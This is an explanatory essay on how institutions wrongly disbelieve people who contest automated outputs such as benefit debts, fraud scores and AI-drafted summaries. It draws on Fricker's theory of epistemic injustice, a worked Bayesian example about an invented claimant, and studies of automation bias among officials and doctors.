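# When People Who Contradict an AI Output Are Disbelieved by the Institution Using It

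## What happens when a person contradicts an automated output

Benefits offices, insurers, hospitals, employers and universities act every day on statements that computer systems produce about people, such as a debt, a fraud score, a face match, a care category or a written summary. Here, an *output* is any such statement, and the *deploying institution* is the body that acts on it, whoever built the software. An *objection* is a reply from the person concerned that the output is wrong, with or without documents to back it. Institutions have refused to believe objections that later turned out to be true. Philosophers discuss these refusals as possible cases of epistemic injustice, which means wronging someone in their capacity as a knower. Lawyers treat them as questions of evidence and the burden of proof. Much of the software in the best-documented cases compares records or keeps accounts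 and involves no machine learning.

### A debt that the claimant does not owe

Ruth, an invented claimant, cleans in a care home and draws a benefit that tops up low wages. She earns 1,140 a month and declares it. In spring the care home changes payroll companies, and for three months both companies report her pay to the tax authority. Her tax record, which she cannot see, now wrongly shows 2,280 a month, although nobody has lied and nobody has yet formed a view of her.

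A program at the benefits office then compares the two sets of figures and finds 3,420 in apparently undeclared earnings. The benefit falls by half of whatever a claimant earns, so the program calculates an overpayment of 1,710. The arithmetic is correct. The problem at this stage is that somebody wrote the program to treat two pay reports as two jobs, which is usually but not always right.

Ruth then gets a notice with a total and a repayment date. It doesn't mention payroll companies or say which months are in question, because the template has no field for them. She knows the sum is wrong but not why. A notice can also fail in simpler ways, such as when the office posts it to an old address or the deadline passes before she finds someone to explain it.

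She telephones to say that she has one job and has declared all her income from it. This is true, but her reply is weak because she has never seen the details of the accusation. She offers to send her payslips from the care home, but the official suspects that she has a second employer, and the payslips cannot rule that out.

The official is on the phone with Ruth and has the tax record on the screen. One call to the care home would probably settle the matter, but it would take part of an afternoon. The official may instead trust the record more than its error rate warrants, mistake her confusion for evasion, or believe her but find that the software doesn't let officials override its output.

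Ruth loses 95 a month for eighteen months, and the deductions start before anyone has checked anything. Her file also carries an overpayment, which another program may later treat as a sign of risk. She can appeal if she does so in time and thinks 1,710 is worth the effort. A reviewer who looks only at the same tax record will reach the same answer, which will then carry more authority. To find the mistake, the reviewer has to ask where the second pay report came from.

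Ruth might instead have a weekend job in a pub that she has kept quiet about, or she might be honest but have forgotten three months of holiday cover at another home. In either case, she could telephone and use exactly the same words. Objectors can be lying or mistaken, and benefits offices match records because some claimants do under-report their pay. An official's disbelief therefore does not prove that a claimant was wronged. Anyone alleging a wrong must also show that the official had, or could easily have got, reason to believe her, and even that may establish only an error.

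### What the objector has to dispute

Ruth's debt was calculated from matched records, as debts were in Australia's Robodebt scheme. Someone who objects to such an output has to show that one of the figures, or the rule for combining them, is wrong. This is hard to do from outside the institution, but at least the question has a correct answer, and a document somewhere can settle it.

A predictive score is much harder to contradict. Suppose 30 of every 100 claimants with a certain fraud score have committed fraud. An honest claimant with that score is one of the other 70, and her honesty does not show that the score is wrong, because the score only describes the rate of fraud in the whole group. She can dispute the data that went in, the model's accuracy for people like her, or the decision to treat a 30 per cent chance as grounds for stopping her payments. The last is often her best argument,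 but it is about policy, and an official on the telephone has no authority to consider it.

When software wrongly matches a person to somebody else's face, name or record, she has to show that she is not that other person. She may be unable to explain anything in the record because she did none of it, and an official can easily mistake her ignorance for concealment. However, a second, independent comparison will often settle the question.

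Needs classifications work differently again. A system might place a disabled man in a band that entitles him to twenty hours of home care a week when he says he needs thirty-five. No document will settle this, because the disagreement is partly about how bad things are and partly about what counts as a need. He is the best witness to how long it takes him to dress or what happens at night, but the official knows he also has an interest in the answer.

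Generated text is the newest kind of automated output. A language model, an AI system that produces text, may draft a doctor's note or summarize an interview. The result can be misleading even if every sentence is accurate, so a person who objects may have to dispute an omission or a change of tone. A commentary published by the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation, raises this concern about asylum interviews, where people express trauma in fragmented and ambiguous ways and a polished summary risks losing the nuance in what they said. An applicant who objects needs the recording or transcript, because otherwise she has only her memory as evidence against a fluent summary.

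### Testimony and credibility

Each of these people is offering testimony, in a technical sense that the sociotechnical researcher Catriona Gray takes from philosophy in *Testimonial Injustice in Governmental AI Systems* (2023). C. A. J. Coady counts a statement as testimony if the speaker offers it as evidence for some claim, has the competence and standing to make it, and addresses an unresolved question on which the hearers need evidence. Peter Graham later gave a weaker definition, which requires only that the speaker intends the audience to take her as qualified and believes that her statement bears on a question they need answered. Ruth's call counts as testimony under both definitions.

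Some philosophers allow that the program's output can be a sort of quasi-testimony. But Gray points out that a machine cannot hear testimony or form a belief from it. For Ruth's word to count, it has to reach a person, or a procedure that a person designed to take account of it.

Credibility is the degree to which a hearer considers a source worth believing on a given matter. Miranda Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, the opening chapter of her book *Epistemic Injustice*, holds that hearers must match the credibility they give a speaker to the evidence that the speaker is offering the truth. A speaker who gets less credibility than the evidence supports suffers a credibility deficit, and one who gets more has a credibility excess. An official who rightly doubts a lying claimant has therefore done nothing wrong. The same terms apply to an automated output, which people can also believe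 more or less than its reliability warrants.

Fricker defines testimonial injustice as a credibility deficit caused by the hearer's prejudice, though other philosophers drop the prejudice condition. Her main example is the trial of Tom Robinson in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, set in Alabama in 1935. Robinson, a young black man, is accused of raping a white girl. His lawyer proves that whoever beat her led with the left fist, and Robinson's left arm is disabled, but the all-white jury convicts him anyway. Fricker insists that the jurors sincerely believe he is guilty despite the evidence, because prejudice has distorted their judgement. She also notes how little Robinson can safely say. When he explains that he did odd jobs for the girl because he felt sorry for her, he loses what trust he had, because it is unacceptable in that courtroom for a black man to pity a white woman.

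Robinson's case is relevant to automated outputs because the jurors heard the evidence and it made no difference. The comparison is limited, though, because the jurors had been taught to distrust him, whereas Ruth's official may have nothing against her and simply trust the tax record.

Hermeneutical injustice occurs earlier, when people try to make sense of what is happening to them. Fricker defines it as an unfair disadvantage caused by a gap in the concepts a society shares. Her example is sexual harassment. Before the term came into use in the 1970s, a woman who suffered it could struggle to explain what was wrong, even to herself. Fricker blames this partly on the exclusion of women from journalism, law, academia and the other occupations that supply such terms. Ruth's difficulty with her letter looks similar but is not yet hermeneutical injustice. She lacks information that a better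 letter would supply, and everyone involved already understands what a duplicate pay report is.

Fricker also distinguishes between treating someone as an informant and treating them as a mere source of information. An informant tells you something, and in believing her you rely on her as a person who knows. A source is anything you can read a fact from. A doctor treats a patient as an informant when she asks where it hurts, and as a source when she studies the patient's scan. She can do both without wronging the patient. Fricker calls it epistemic objectification when a person is wrongly treated only as a source, despite being able and entitled to be an informant.

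### Obviation, diminishment and impugnment

Gray uses this theory to classify how government systems treat what people say about themselves. She considers only systems used in public policy that produce an output about a person and test or contest that person's own account. She deliberately defines AI broadly to include statistical and rule-based software as well as machine learning. She names three manoeuvres and acknowledges that they overlap.

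*Obviation* makes testimony unnecessary because the institution gets its information elsewhere instead of asking the person. Gray's examples include computer vision systems that supposedly detect sexuality, personality or emotional state from a person's face, gait or eye movements. Most of these have stayed in research settings, and many critics call them pseudoscience. A more consequential example is a score that American state authorities used to predict whether a defendant would reoffend. The score drew on 137 questions, which defendants answered or officials filled in from criminal records. Gray argues that this barely counts as asking. A defendant who reports how often he got into fights at school cannot add context and does not know what question his answer will help to decide. By Graham's definition he is therefore not testifying, and the institution is only using him as a source.

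Gray thinks an institution wrongs people even if it never asks for their word. She calls this a particularly grave form of epistemic injustice, because the institution treats what people know about themselves as superfluous. That seems too strong as a general rule. Gray herself accepts that reading information from a body is sometimes fine, as in medicine, and a benefits office that takes pay figures straight from employers spares honest claimants a good deal of paperwork. The harm is easier to see once somebody objects. If the office built its process on the assumption that it would never need to ask Ruth anything, there may be no stage at which her answer could change the result.

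In *diminishment*, the institution still considers the testimony but gives it less weight. Gray's main example is Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting software. Over several years, prosecutors wrongly pursued hundreds of workers for theft, false accounting and fraud based on discrepancies caused by the flawed software. Courts later found that the Post Office had wrongly presented Horizon as reliable, which in effect left defendants to prove that no losses had occurred. Gray links this to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output and overlook evidence against it. But she adds that staff can knowingly rely on software without believing in it, even when they suspect a fault, if others treat it as authoritative.

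She also cites the Dutch system that flagged childcare benefit claims as possibly incorrect or fraudulent. The suspected mechanism in that case is different. Researchers call it selective adherence, meaning that officials follow an output more readily when it fits a stereotype they already hold about the person. The scheme also had to recover more money than it cost, which added pressure to follow the output.

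Does believing the machine more mean believing the person less? Fricker holds that credibility is not a finite good, so giving one speaker too much need not mean giving another too little. Gray sides with the philosopher José Medina, who holds that judgements of credibility are comparative. The dispute may not matter much when a person objects to an output. Ruth's monthly pay cannot be both 1,140 and 2,280, so the more confidence the official has in the higher figure, the less they can have in the lower one. Fricker herself describes Robinson's trial as "a zero-sum contest" between his word and his accuser's.

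*Impugnment* casts doubt on the quality of the testimony itself and needs no rival account of the facts. Gray's example is iBorderCtrl, a research project with European Commission funding that aimed to detect deception in people crossing into the EU. Its designers hoped to find "biomarkers of deceit" in travellers' tiny facial movements. Psychologists have disputed the premise, because no definitive and reliable cues to lying are known. Many tools of this sort only flag a case for further attention, but even a flag is difficult for a traveller to contest. Ruth could in principle produce the care home's payroll filings, whereas the flag contains no claim about the traveller's journey that a document could refute. If he protests that he was telling the truth, the guard has already been warned about his truthfulness.

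## When disbelief is an error and when it is an injustice

The evidence may support an official's doubts about Ruth. Before anyone can call those doubts an error, let alone an injustice, they need to know roughly how likely it was that she was telling the truth. For a fraud flag, a few percentages are enough to estimate this.

### How much an objection should count

Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 claims, of which 2 per cent are fraudulent. Its software flags 90 per cent of the fraudulent claims and 5 per cent of the honest ones. That makes 180 true flags among the 200 fraudulent claims and 490 false flags among the 9,800 honest ones. So 27 per cent of the 670 people flagged have committed fraud.

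An official could easily mistake the share of fraudsters who get flagged, which is 90 per cent, for the share of flagged people who are fraudsters. The second share depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all claims that are fraudulent. If 20 per cent of claims were fraudulent, the same software would produce 1,800 true flags and 400 false ones, so 82 per cent of flagged claimants would be guilty.

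Bayes' rule is the general formula for this calculation. Let F mean that the claimant committed fraud, H that she is honest, and E some piece of evidence. Then the probability of fraud given the evidence is

P(F | E) = P(E | F) × P(F) ÷ [P(E | F) × P(F) + P(E | H) × P(H)]

When evidence arrives in stages, it is easier to work with odds:

odds of fraud after E = odds of fraud before E × [P(E | F) ÷ P(E | H)]

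The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often guilty and honest people would produce this evidence. Before the flag, the odds of fraud are 2 to 98. The flag multiplies them by 18 (0.90 ÷ 0.05), which gives 180 to 490, as before. Whatever the claimant does next multiplies the odds again by its own likelihood ratio.

| What happens after the flag | Honest claimants who do this | Guilty claimants who do this | Probability of fraud |
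|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 27% |
| She denies the fraud | 100% | 95% | 26% |
| She produces a recent payslip | 70% | 10% | 5% |
| She cannot produce a recent payslip | 30% | 90% | 52% |
| She cannot produce an old payslip | 80% | 90% | 29% |

An unsupported denial is weak evidence, because nearly everyone accused of fraud denies it. An official who hears one and doesn't change her mind is reasoning correctly, provided she initially put the chance of fraud at 27 per cent rather than 90.

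In both of the last two rows, an official asks for a payslip and the claimant can't produce it. If 70 per cent of honest people could produce it, her failure makes fraud slightly more likely than not. If only 20 per cent of honest people still have a payslip from that year, the official learns almost nothing from her failure. A missing document counts against someone only to the extent that an honest person would have kept it, so an institution that reopens old claims should infer very little from missing paperwork. However, producing an old payslip can be as strong evidence of honesty as producing a new one. The table assumes that 10 per cent of guilty people can produce a payslip, however old it is. If guilty people instead lose payslips at the same rate as honest people, failing to produce an old one raises the probability of fraud to 31 per cent, but producing one still cuts it to 5 per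 cent.

The 70 per cent figure also has to describe honest people whom the software has flagged, and they may differ from honest claimants in general. Software that compares pay records will tend to flag people with several short jobs or disorganised employers, who are also the least likely to have a full set of payslips. An official who judges them as if they were average claimants will give missing payslips too much weight as evidence against them.

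The document must also bear on the accusation. Ruth's payslips would lower the probability of fraud much less than the payslip in the table, because they can't rule out a second employer. Her best evidence is the change of payroll companies. If 30 per cent of honest flagged claimants and 1 per cent of guilty ones could offer an explanation that checks out, such an explanation would bring the probability of fraud down to about 1 per cent. But she can't offer hers unless somebody tells her that the dispute is about two pay reports.

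### Mistakes, shortcuts and prejudice

An official who reads the flag as 90 per cent proof of fraud violates Fricker's rule that hearers must match credibility to the evidence. Even after the claimant produces a payslip that should lower the probability of fraud to 5 per cent, an official who started from 90 per cent will still put it at 56 per cent and think the claimant more likely guilty than not.

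That is a credibility deficit, but Fricker would not call it a testimonial injustice if the official had only confused two percentages. In her example, an ethicist looks up a man online, mistakes him for a medical doctor when he is a medical ethicist, and so gives little weight to his opinion on a debate in ethics. The mistake is innocent, and she thinks it would not insult or undermine him as a knower even if a hopelessly careless search had caused it. She concedes that this is largely a matter of terminology, and that others may call innocent errors a weak form of testimonial injustice. Her own prejudice condition requires an ethical fault in the hearer, not just carelessness.

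The prejudice need not concern race or sex. Referees at a science journal who dogmatically distrust a research method do a testimonial injustice to the scientists who use it. Fricker calls such cases incidental because the scientists don't face this prejudice in other parts of their lives, although it may wreck their careers. Her central case is a credibility deficit caused by prejudice about a person's social identity, where the same prejudice also exposes the person to legal, economic or political injustice. Contempt for benefit claimants is probably closer to this central case, since landlords and employers can share it.

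*Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods* (2018) argues that the duty to match credibility to evidence, which it calls the evidentialist norm, cannot rule out two further kinds of testimonial injustice, one distributive and one normative. Ruth's case shows a simpler gap. An official who looks only at the tax record and believes exactly what it supports has obeyed the norm, even though she neglected to make the one phone call that would have changed what the evidence supported.

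Prejudice may cause the credibility deficit less often than the literature assumes, according to de Bruin (2025) in *Self-fulfilling testimonial injustice*. He separates motivated belief, which people hold because it suits them, from cognitive bias, which comes from mental shortcuts. Only motivated belief clearly involves the ill will that Fricker has in mind, and he thinks shortcuts explain most wrong judgements of credibility. His example of a shortcut is the belief that Floridians are elderly. Only 17 per cent of them are 65 or over, but the national figure is 13 per cent, and people focus on whatever makes a group stand out. The same shortcut would lead an official to think of flagged claimants as cheats, because fraud is about thirteen times as common among them as among claimants generally, even though most of them are honest. An official could form this belief without hostility to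 anyone.

De Bruin does not call such judgements harmless, since the differences that feed the shortcut may themselves come from injustice, such as unequal access to education. He also discusses low opinions of people's credibility that become true because others act on them. Fricker had noticed this in *The Talented Mr Ripley*, where Marge Sherwood correctly suspects a murder but is disbelieved so steadily that she becomes frustrated and incoherent and begins to look unreliable. A fraud flag could have the same effect. If flagged claimants face longer interviews and stricter demands than others, more of them will contradict themselves. An official who expected them to be poor witnesses may then have evidence that fully supports that opinion, so the evidentialist norm will not expose the problem.

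### Hummel's demand for evidence

Hummel's *Privilege Under Review* (August 2026) uses the distinction between bias and prejudice to challenge writers on epistemic injustice and medical AI. It points out that researchers have studied automation bias among clinicians fairly well but have seldom investigated whether prejudice leads clinicians to discount what patients say. If a doctor overrides a patient because she trusts software too much, that may be bad medicine, but nobody has yet shown that it is an epistemic injustice on Fricker's definition. Replacing prejudice with another condition, as Elizabeth Anderson's account of unjust institutions does, still requires evidence that the new condition holds.

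Hummel adds that some discounting is correct. He borrows an argument from David Coady (not the C. A. J. Coady who defined testimony). Coady's *Two concepts of epistemic injustice* (2010) describes a tension between the unjust distribution of goods such as education and the unjust refusal of belief. If society has unfairly left a group ignorant about a question, its members are likely to be wrong about it, and hearers may do well not to believe them. Coady prefers to resolve this by separating the matters on which people are unjustly ignorant from those on which others unjustly disbelieve them. This works well for Ruth, who does not know how the program compares records but does know how many jobs she has.

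The other argument is Byskov's (2020). *What Makes Epistemic Injustice an "Injustice"?* sets out five conditions for epistemic injustice. The hearer must be prejudiced, and the person must be disadvantaged by the discrimination, be affected by the decision, have knowledge relevant to it, and also suffer from other social injustices. Hummel relies on the requirement of relevant knowledge. Passengers care a great deal about the safety of their plane, but the crew does them no epistemic injustice by ignoring their views on how to fly it. The requirement of other social injustices is more doubtful. As Byskov words it, a prosperous taxpayer could be charged a false debt and treated with contempt by an official, and still have no complaint of epistemic injustice.

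Most objectors are unlike the passengers, however. Ruth, for example, is reporting a fact about her own life that she is better placed to know than anyone who relies on the tax record. Hummel imagines a tool so accurate at predicting addiction that doctors ignore what patients say about their own risk, and suggests that patients might then have no relevant knowledge to contribute. That could be true of a forecast, since people may be poor judges of what they will do next year, but it is much less plausible for a statement about the past. The fraud software in the example is right about 95 per cent of honest claimants, and each of the 490 people it wrongly flags still knows something that would correct it. An official can use the software's average accuracy to decide how much to trust a flag before anyone has objected, but an objection is further evidence.

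Hummel does accept that one system causes injustice. NarxCare is an American program that scores patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs, and Giorgia Pozzi has argued that it can suppress patients' own accounts. Hummel agrees because of its accuracy problems. In one validation study of a risk measure within the program, the patients it wrongly flagged were more likely to report disability, poor health and severe pain. This verdict is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument, because inaccuracy shows that patients know things the score leaves out and get less credibility than they deserve, but not that prejudice is the reason. If inaccurate scores that disproportionately affect disabled patients are enough for injustice, then he has dropped the prejudice condition in the case where he finds an injustice. He could reply that the unequal pattern makes the disbelief unjust, as prejudice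 does for Fricker, but then a similar pattern in a benefits office would also count as injustice.

He also asks whether proving an injustice settles what to do. Justice is one of several principles in medical ethics, and he thinks a doctor's duty to do good might sometimes outweigh it. A benefits office could similarly argue that believing more people would let more fraud through. This is a weak excuse in Ruth's case, because a quick check would make the office's decision more accurate.

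The demand for evidence is reasonable, but a lack of evidence should carry limited weight. The rule about missing payslips also applies to missing studies. If few people have looked for prejudice among officials who reject objections, a shortage of findings is about as likely whether the prejudice is common or rare. Hummel himself says the subject is understudied. He also accepts that a narrow idea of what counts as evidence could exclude the people whose testimony is in question, such as patients with fibromyalgia, which standard tests don't detect.

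A researcher could test for identity prejudice in a benefits office by giving officials files that contain the same objection and differ only in the claimant's apparent sex, ethnicity or class. If officials accepted the objection more often from some groups than from others, that would be good evidence of discrimination. It would not quite establish prejudice, because a shortcut like the one about Floridians could produce the same difference. To tell prejudice from a shortcut, the researcher could give the officials strong evidence for the claimant and see who changes their mind, because Fricker defines prejudice partly by its resistance to counter-evidence.

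### Rejecting the message and not the speaker

Officials may have nothing against Ruth and still refuse to believe that the computer is wrong. *Content-Focused Epistemic Injustice* (Dembroff and Whitcomb, 2019) describes a wrong in which the hearer is prejudiced against what the speaker says. In the 1980s, Reagan administration officials rejected experts' warnings about HIV partly because they associated the disease with gay people. Most of the experts were heterosexual white men, so prejudice against the speakers is an unlikely explanation. *A Tale of Two Injustices* (Emmalon Davis, 2021) similarly distinguishes testimonial injustice based on identity from testimonial injustice based on content, and argues that the two compound each other.

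Dembroff and Whitcomb hold that a hearer commits this injustice if she rejects an assertion at least partly because of a prejudice involving its content. The prejudice may be against a group the assertion is about, or one the hearer merely associates with the subject. They add a preemptive version, in which prejudice leads someone to prevent the assertion from reaching an audience. They also note that disbelief is often selective. The jurors in *To Kill a Mockingbird* believed Tom Robinson when he said he did chores for his accuser, but not when he said he was innocent. Similarly, an official who disbelieves Ruth when she contradicts an AI output would no doubt believe her about her address.

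This only partly answers Hummel, because the stated conditions still require prejudice against an oppressed group. Simple faith in software doesn't meet them, because "your program has counted my wages twice" is a statement about a program. The conditions would apply if officials had come to associate "the computer is wrong" with benefit cheats and rejected it for that reason, whoever said it. Dembroff and Whitcomb call a version without any prejudice "a live possibility", but leave it for others to work out.

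Their account of the harm is more useful here. They think the main victims are the people the rejected statement is about, who suffer because others know too little about them or believe false things about them. Claimants can suffer in this way without ever objecting. Suppose the benefits office dismisses every objection and records all 670 flags as fraud. Its files will then show a fraud rate of 6.7 per cent when the real rate is 2 per cent. An official who starts from the false rate, even if she reasons correctly from there, will put the probability that the next flagged claimant is guilty at 56 per cent, about twice the true figure.

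Researchers could test for this kind of disbelief by having different people make the same claim. If officials reject the claim of double counting from Ruth but accept it from her employer's accountant, they are responding to who she is or to what she can be expected to know. If they reject it from both, they are responding to the claim itself. Repeating the test with the original accusation coming from a colleague instead of a program would show whether officials were favoring the software in particular.

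### Four ways for a complaint to fail

*Analyzing Epistemic Injustice*, by Hulstijn, Dong and Markovich of the University of Luxembourg, combines these ideas into a single scheme for complaints about government systems. It starts from a model of communication in which the claimant must send a message, put her meaning into words and present it as valid, and the official must receive it, understand it and accept it. Communication can fail at any of these six steps, and the paper places four types of injustice among them.

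| Type | Why the complaint fails | How it might happen to Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional | She lacks technical, legal or procedural knowledge, or anyone to help her | Nobody tells her that the program counted two pay reports |
| Testimonial | Officials distrust her group, or demand documents that her group cannot get | The official assumes that low-paid cleaners hide second jobs |
| Hermeneutical | She knows something is wrong but not the legal terms for it | She says the letter "isn't right" and never disputes the calculation |
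| Content-based | Officials are sure that the system cannot be wrong | The official would reject the claim of double counting from anyone |

The types can occur together. In the Monty Hall problem, a probability puzzle about a game show, the columnist Marilyn vos Savant gave the correct answer and thousands of readers wrote to say she was wrong. Most found the answer itself unbelievable, but some brought up that she was a woman. Hulstijn and colleagues also describe how one type can lead to another. An official who is certain the system is right will wonder why the claimant says otherwise, and may conclude that she is lying for money.

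Two of the categories are broader than their names suggest. The hermeneutical type covers anyone who doesn't know tax law, whereas Fricker requires a gap in the concepts that a whole society shares. The content-based type covers officials who trust their software too much, with no mention of the prejudice that Dembroff and Whitcomb require.

The scheme comes with a logical notation. Write Kₐφ for "the claimant knows φ" and Bₒφ for "the official believes φ", where φ is some fact, such as that Ruth has only one job. A failure to recognise what someone knows can then take two forms:

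Kₐφ ∧ Bₒ¬Kₐφ (she knows it, and the official believes that she does not)

Kₐφ ∧ ¬BₒKₐφ (she knows it, and the official does not believe that she does)

The first formula implies the second, as long as the official's beliefs are consistent. The second is much weaker, because it also covers an official with no opinion about Ruth. The first formula leads to a refusal if we also assume that an official grants a payment only if she believes the evidence for it, and that an official who accepts a fact also believes the claimant knows it. Under these assumptions, an official who thinks Ruth doesn't know she has only one job can't accept that Ruth has only one job, so the official refuses to pay. Hulstijn and colleagues regard assumptions like the second as irrational. Such assumptions make the official's view of the facts depend on her view of the claimant, when she could settle the facts by calling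 the care home, whatever she thinks of the claimant.

Content-based injustice leads to the same result by a different route. If everyone in the office believes that φ is false, they must also believe that Ruth doesn't know it, since nobody can know something false. Both routes end in Bₒ¬Kₐφ, so an investigator can't tell from the formula alone whether the official began with a low opinion of Ruth or with complete confidence in the software.

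The notation also cannot distinguish an injustice from sensible caution. If an official works out that a flagged claimant has a 27 per cent probability of being guilty, and reserves judgement until the payslip arrives, the official still satisfies the second formula for each of the 490 honest people. The notation cannot express degrees of belief, social power or identity prejudice, and it leaves out hermeneutical injustice. Hulstijn and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. To apply even the simple formulas, an investigator would have to know what the claimant knew and what the official thought about it at the time, but a case file may contain only the decision.

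They apply the four types to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. They class the lack of explanation for rejections as distributional, and officials' ignoring or rejecting complaints as content-based and testimonial. They also class as hermeneutical the rule that a parent with one discrepancy had to repay the whole benefit. That label fits less well, because the rule was a disproportionate penalty that could ruin even a parent who understood it perfectly.

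Managers of the fraud team accepted that about 20 per cent of the people on their list were "good guys". Even if the other 80 per cent were guilty, a document as informative as the payslip in the example would have cut the probability that a person on the list was guilty from 80 per cent to 36. But the office gave parents no opportunity to correct their statements, which closed off one way of finding out which of the people it was pursuing were innocent.

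Hulstijn, Dong and Markovich (2024) extend the analysis to Australia's Robodebt in *Epistemic Injustice and Government Information Systems*. In their earlier paper, they wrongly say that Robodebt used machine learning to estimate missing income, when the scheme worked by matching records. The mistake makes little difference to the four types, because none of them depends on how the software works.

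### Measuring the gap

A numerical measure of misjudged credibility would allow comparisons between offices or groups of claimants. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi, 2026) defines an epistemic deficit as the distance between an ideal condition and the actual one. For testimony, the ideal is that a speaker's credibility (c) equals her reliability (r), so the deficit is |r − c|. This measure separates the size of an error from its cause. It doesn't avoid the dispute about prejudice, because the paper counts deficits as an injustice only when they are systematic and identity-based prejudice structures them.

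In the fraud example, if every flagged claimant denies fraud, 73 per cent of the denials are true. An official who thinks each flag is 90 per cent likely to be right gives each denial a credibility of 10 per cent, so the gap is 0.63. An official who believes every denial has a gap of 0.27 in the other direction. The formula takes the absolute value, so it records both gaps as positive numbers, although Quaresmini and colleagues are concerned with shortfalls and leave excess credibility for later work. Anyone using the measure on real decisions should keep the sign to distinguish officials who are too trusting from those who are too suspicious.

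It is harder to decide whose reliability r should measure. If r is the rate for all flagged claimants, an official who gives Ruth that group's 73 per cent credibility has a gap of zero, even though everything Ruth says is true. If r is Ruth's own reliability, the official has given her too little credibility, despite making the best use of what the official knew. The group rate is a fairer standard for judging the official, while Ruth's own reliability comes closer to measuring what she has lost. An audit should report which one it used.

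Quaresmini and colleagues also use indices from economics, such as the Gini index of inequality, to measure how a good like credibility is distributed across a population. They have tested these only in a simulated social network of 100 users in two equal groups. Attention became more unequal overall when the platform boosted the influence of a random half of the users than when it boosted one of the groups, but boosting one group divided attention far more along group lines. Similarly, a benefits office could have a modest average gap that falls almost entirely on, say, claimants with foreign names, and a single overall figure would not show this.

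They name the choice of proxy, the observable measure that stands in for credibility or reliability, as the central difficulty. The obvious proxy for reliability, the share of objections that succeed on appeal, is a poor one because it omits everyone who gave up and because some reviewers will have repeated the original mistake. An office would do better to draw a random sample of flagged claims, including uncontested ones, and pay independent investigators to find out what happened in each. For credibility, officials could record how likely they think the claimant is to be right, before they learn the result and before they apply the rules that determine the decision. Without that record, an auditor can't tell an official who disbelieved Ruth from one who believed her but had no power to cancel the debt.

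## How staff weigh a person's word against an output

Most experiments on this subject record what people decide after seeing an output, and very few measure whom they believed. The recorded decisions do show how often officials and doctors stick to an output that other evidence contradicts.

### Officials and caseworkers

A series of Dutch experiments tested two reasons why officials might follow bad advice. One was automation bias, which here meant trusting an algorithm's prediction more than a human expert's. The other was selective adherence to advice that fits a stereotype. Participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert. When the researchers varied the teachers' ethnic background, participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher was from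 a negatively stereotyped minority, whether an algorithm or a person had made the prediction. The researchers found neither effect in a later version with 1,345 civil servants. They ran it soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made civil servants more alert to discrimination.

These results apply only partly to Ruth's case because they compare trust in a program with trust in a human expert, while her official has to choose between a program and a claimant. An official who trusts programs and experts equally may still trust both far more than a cleaner on the phone.

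*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied real decisions by hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who choose which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016 they saw a risk score from 1 to 20, and the highest scores made an investigation "mandatory" unless a supervisor agreed to drop the case. A technical fault fed some wrong inputs into the model, so workers occasionally saw a wrong score. They investigated 66 per cent of all cases marked mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those marked by mistake.

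Nobody had told the workers about the fault, but they could hear the call and open the original records, and they had learned the job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access and experience helped, although a retrospective study can't establish which part mattered.

The workers were better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score was too low and about 30 per cent of the rest. Scores that were too high made no such clear difference, except in the top band, and even there workers investigated more than half of the cases marked by mistake. A family wrongly marked as dangerous could therefore rely less on workers to catch the error. A "wrong" score in this study is one that differs from what the model would have calculated with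 the right inputs, and it may or may not have been wrong about the child.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial in another American child protection agency, with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report, and for a random set of families they could also consult a risk score. Children in those families later had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injury, although the agency investigated no more families overall. The teams did not simply send investigators to the families with high scores. Notes from their discussions suggest that teams with the score no longer had to search through a family's history and focused instead on things the score left out, such as a recent change at home.

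This is the best evidence that staff can use a score without always deferring to it. But no parent took part in the discussions. The teams had a few minutes to consider a caller's allegation and some records, and families whose cases they dropped often never learned that anyone had reported them.

Staff who don't know the right answer have little basis for rejecting a fluent wrong one. Nava developed a chatbot to help caseworkers explain program rules, and evaluated it partly through a randomized trial in which 125 caseworkers were shown generated answers to hypothetical client questions. Without a chatbot, caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits got 49 per cent of difficult questions of this sort right. When an output is wrong, a client who says "that isn't the rule" may be the only warning the caseworker gets.

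### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Researchers have tested doctors more often than officials. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that predates the current language models, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, reports that wrong suggestions cut the share of correct readings from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced. Because the product did not exist, the experiment measured how doctors respond to advice they believe comes from an AI.

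*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. The researchers planted serious errors in the advice for one group. About 70 per cent of participants chose to consult the advice, and the group given the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The other group received error-free advice, which may have raised its scores, so the trial does not show how much worse bad advice is than none.

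In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology doctors to answer each question alone, then showed them a model's answer with citations and let them change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent across 736 decisions. In 48 of those decisions, the doctor was right at first and the model was wrong. The doctors kept the right answer in 64.6 per cent of these cases.

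The citations seem to have made a large difference. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the citations supported the model's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the doctors rated the citations after reading the answer, so some may have been persuaded first and then judged the citations generously. Still, Ruth's official is in a similar position. The tax record on the screen is a citation for the debt, and it does show 2,280 a month.

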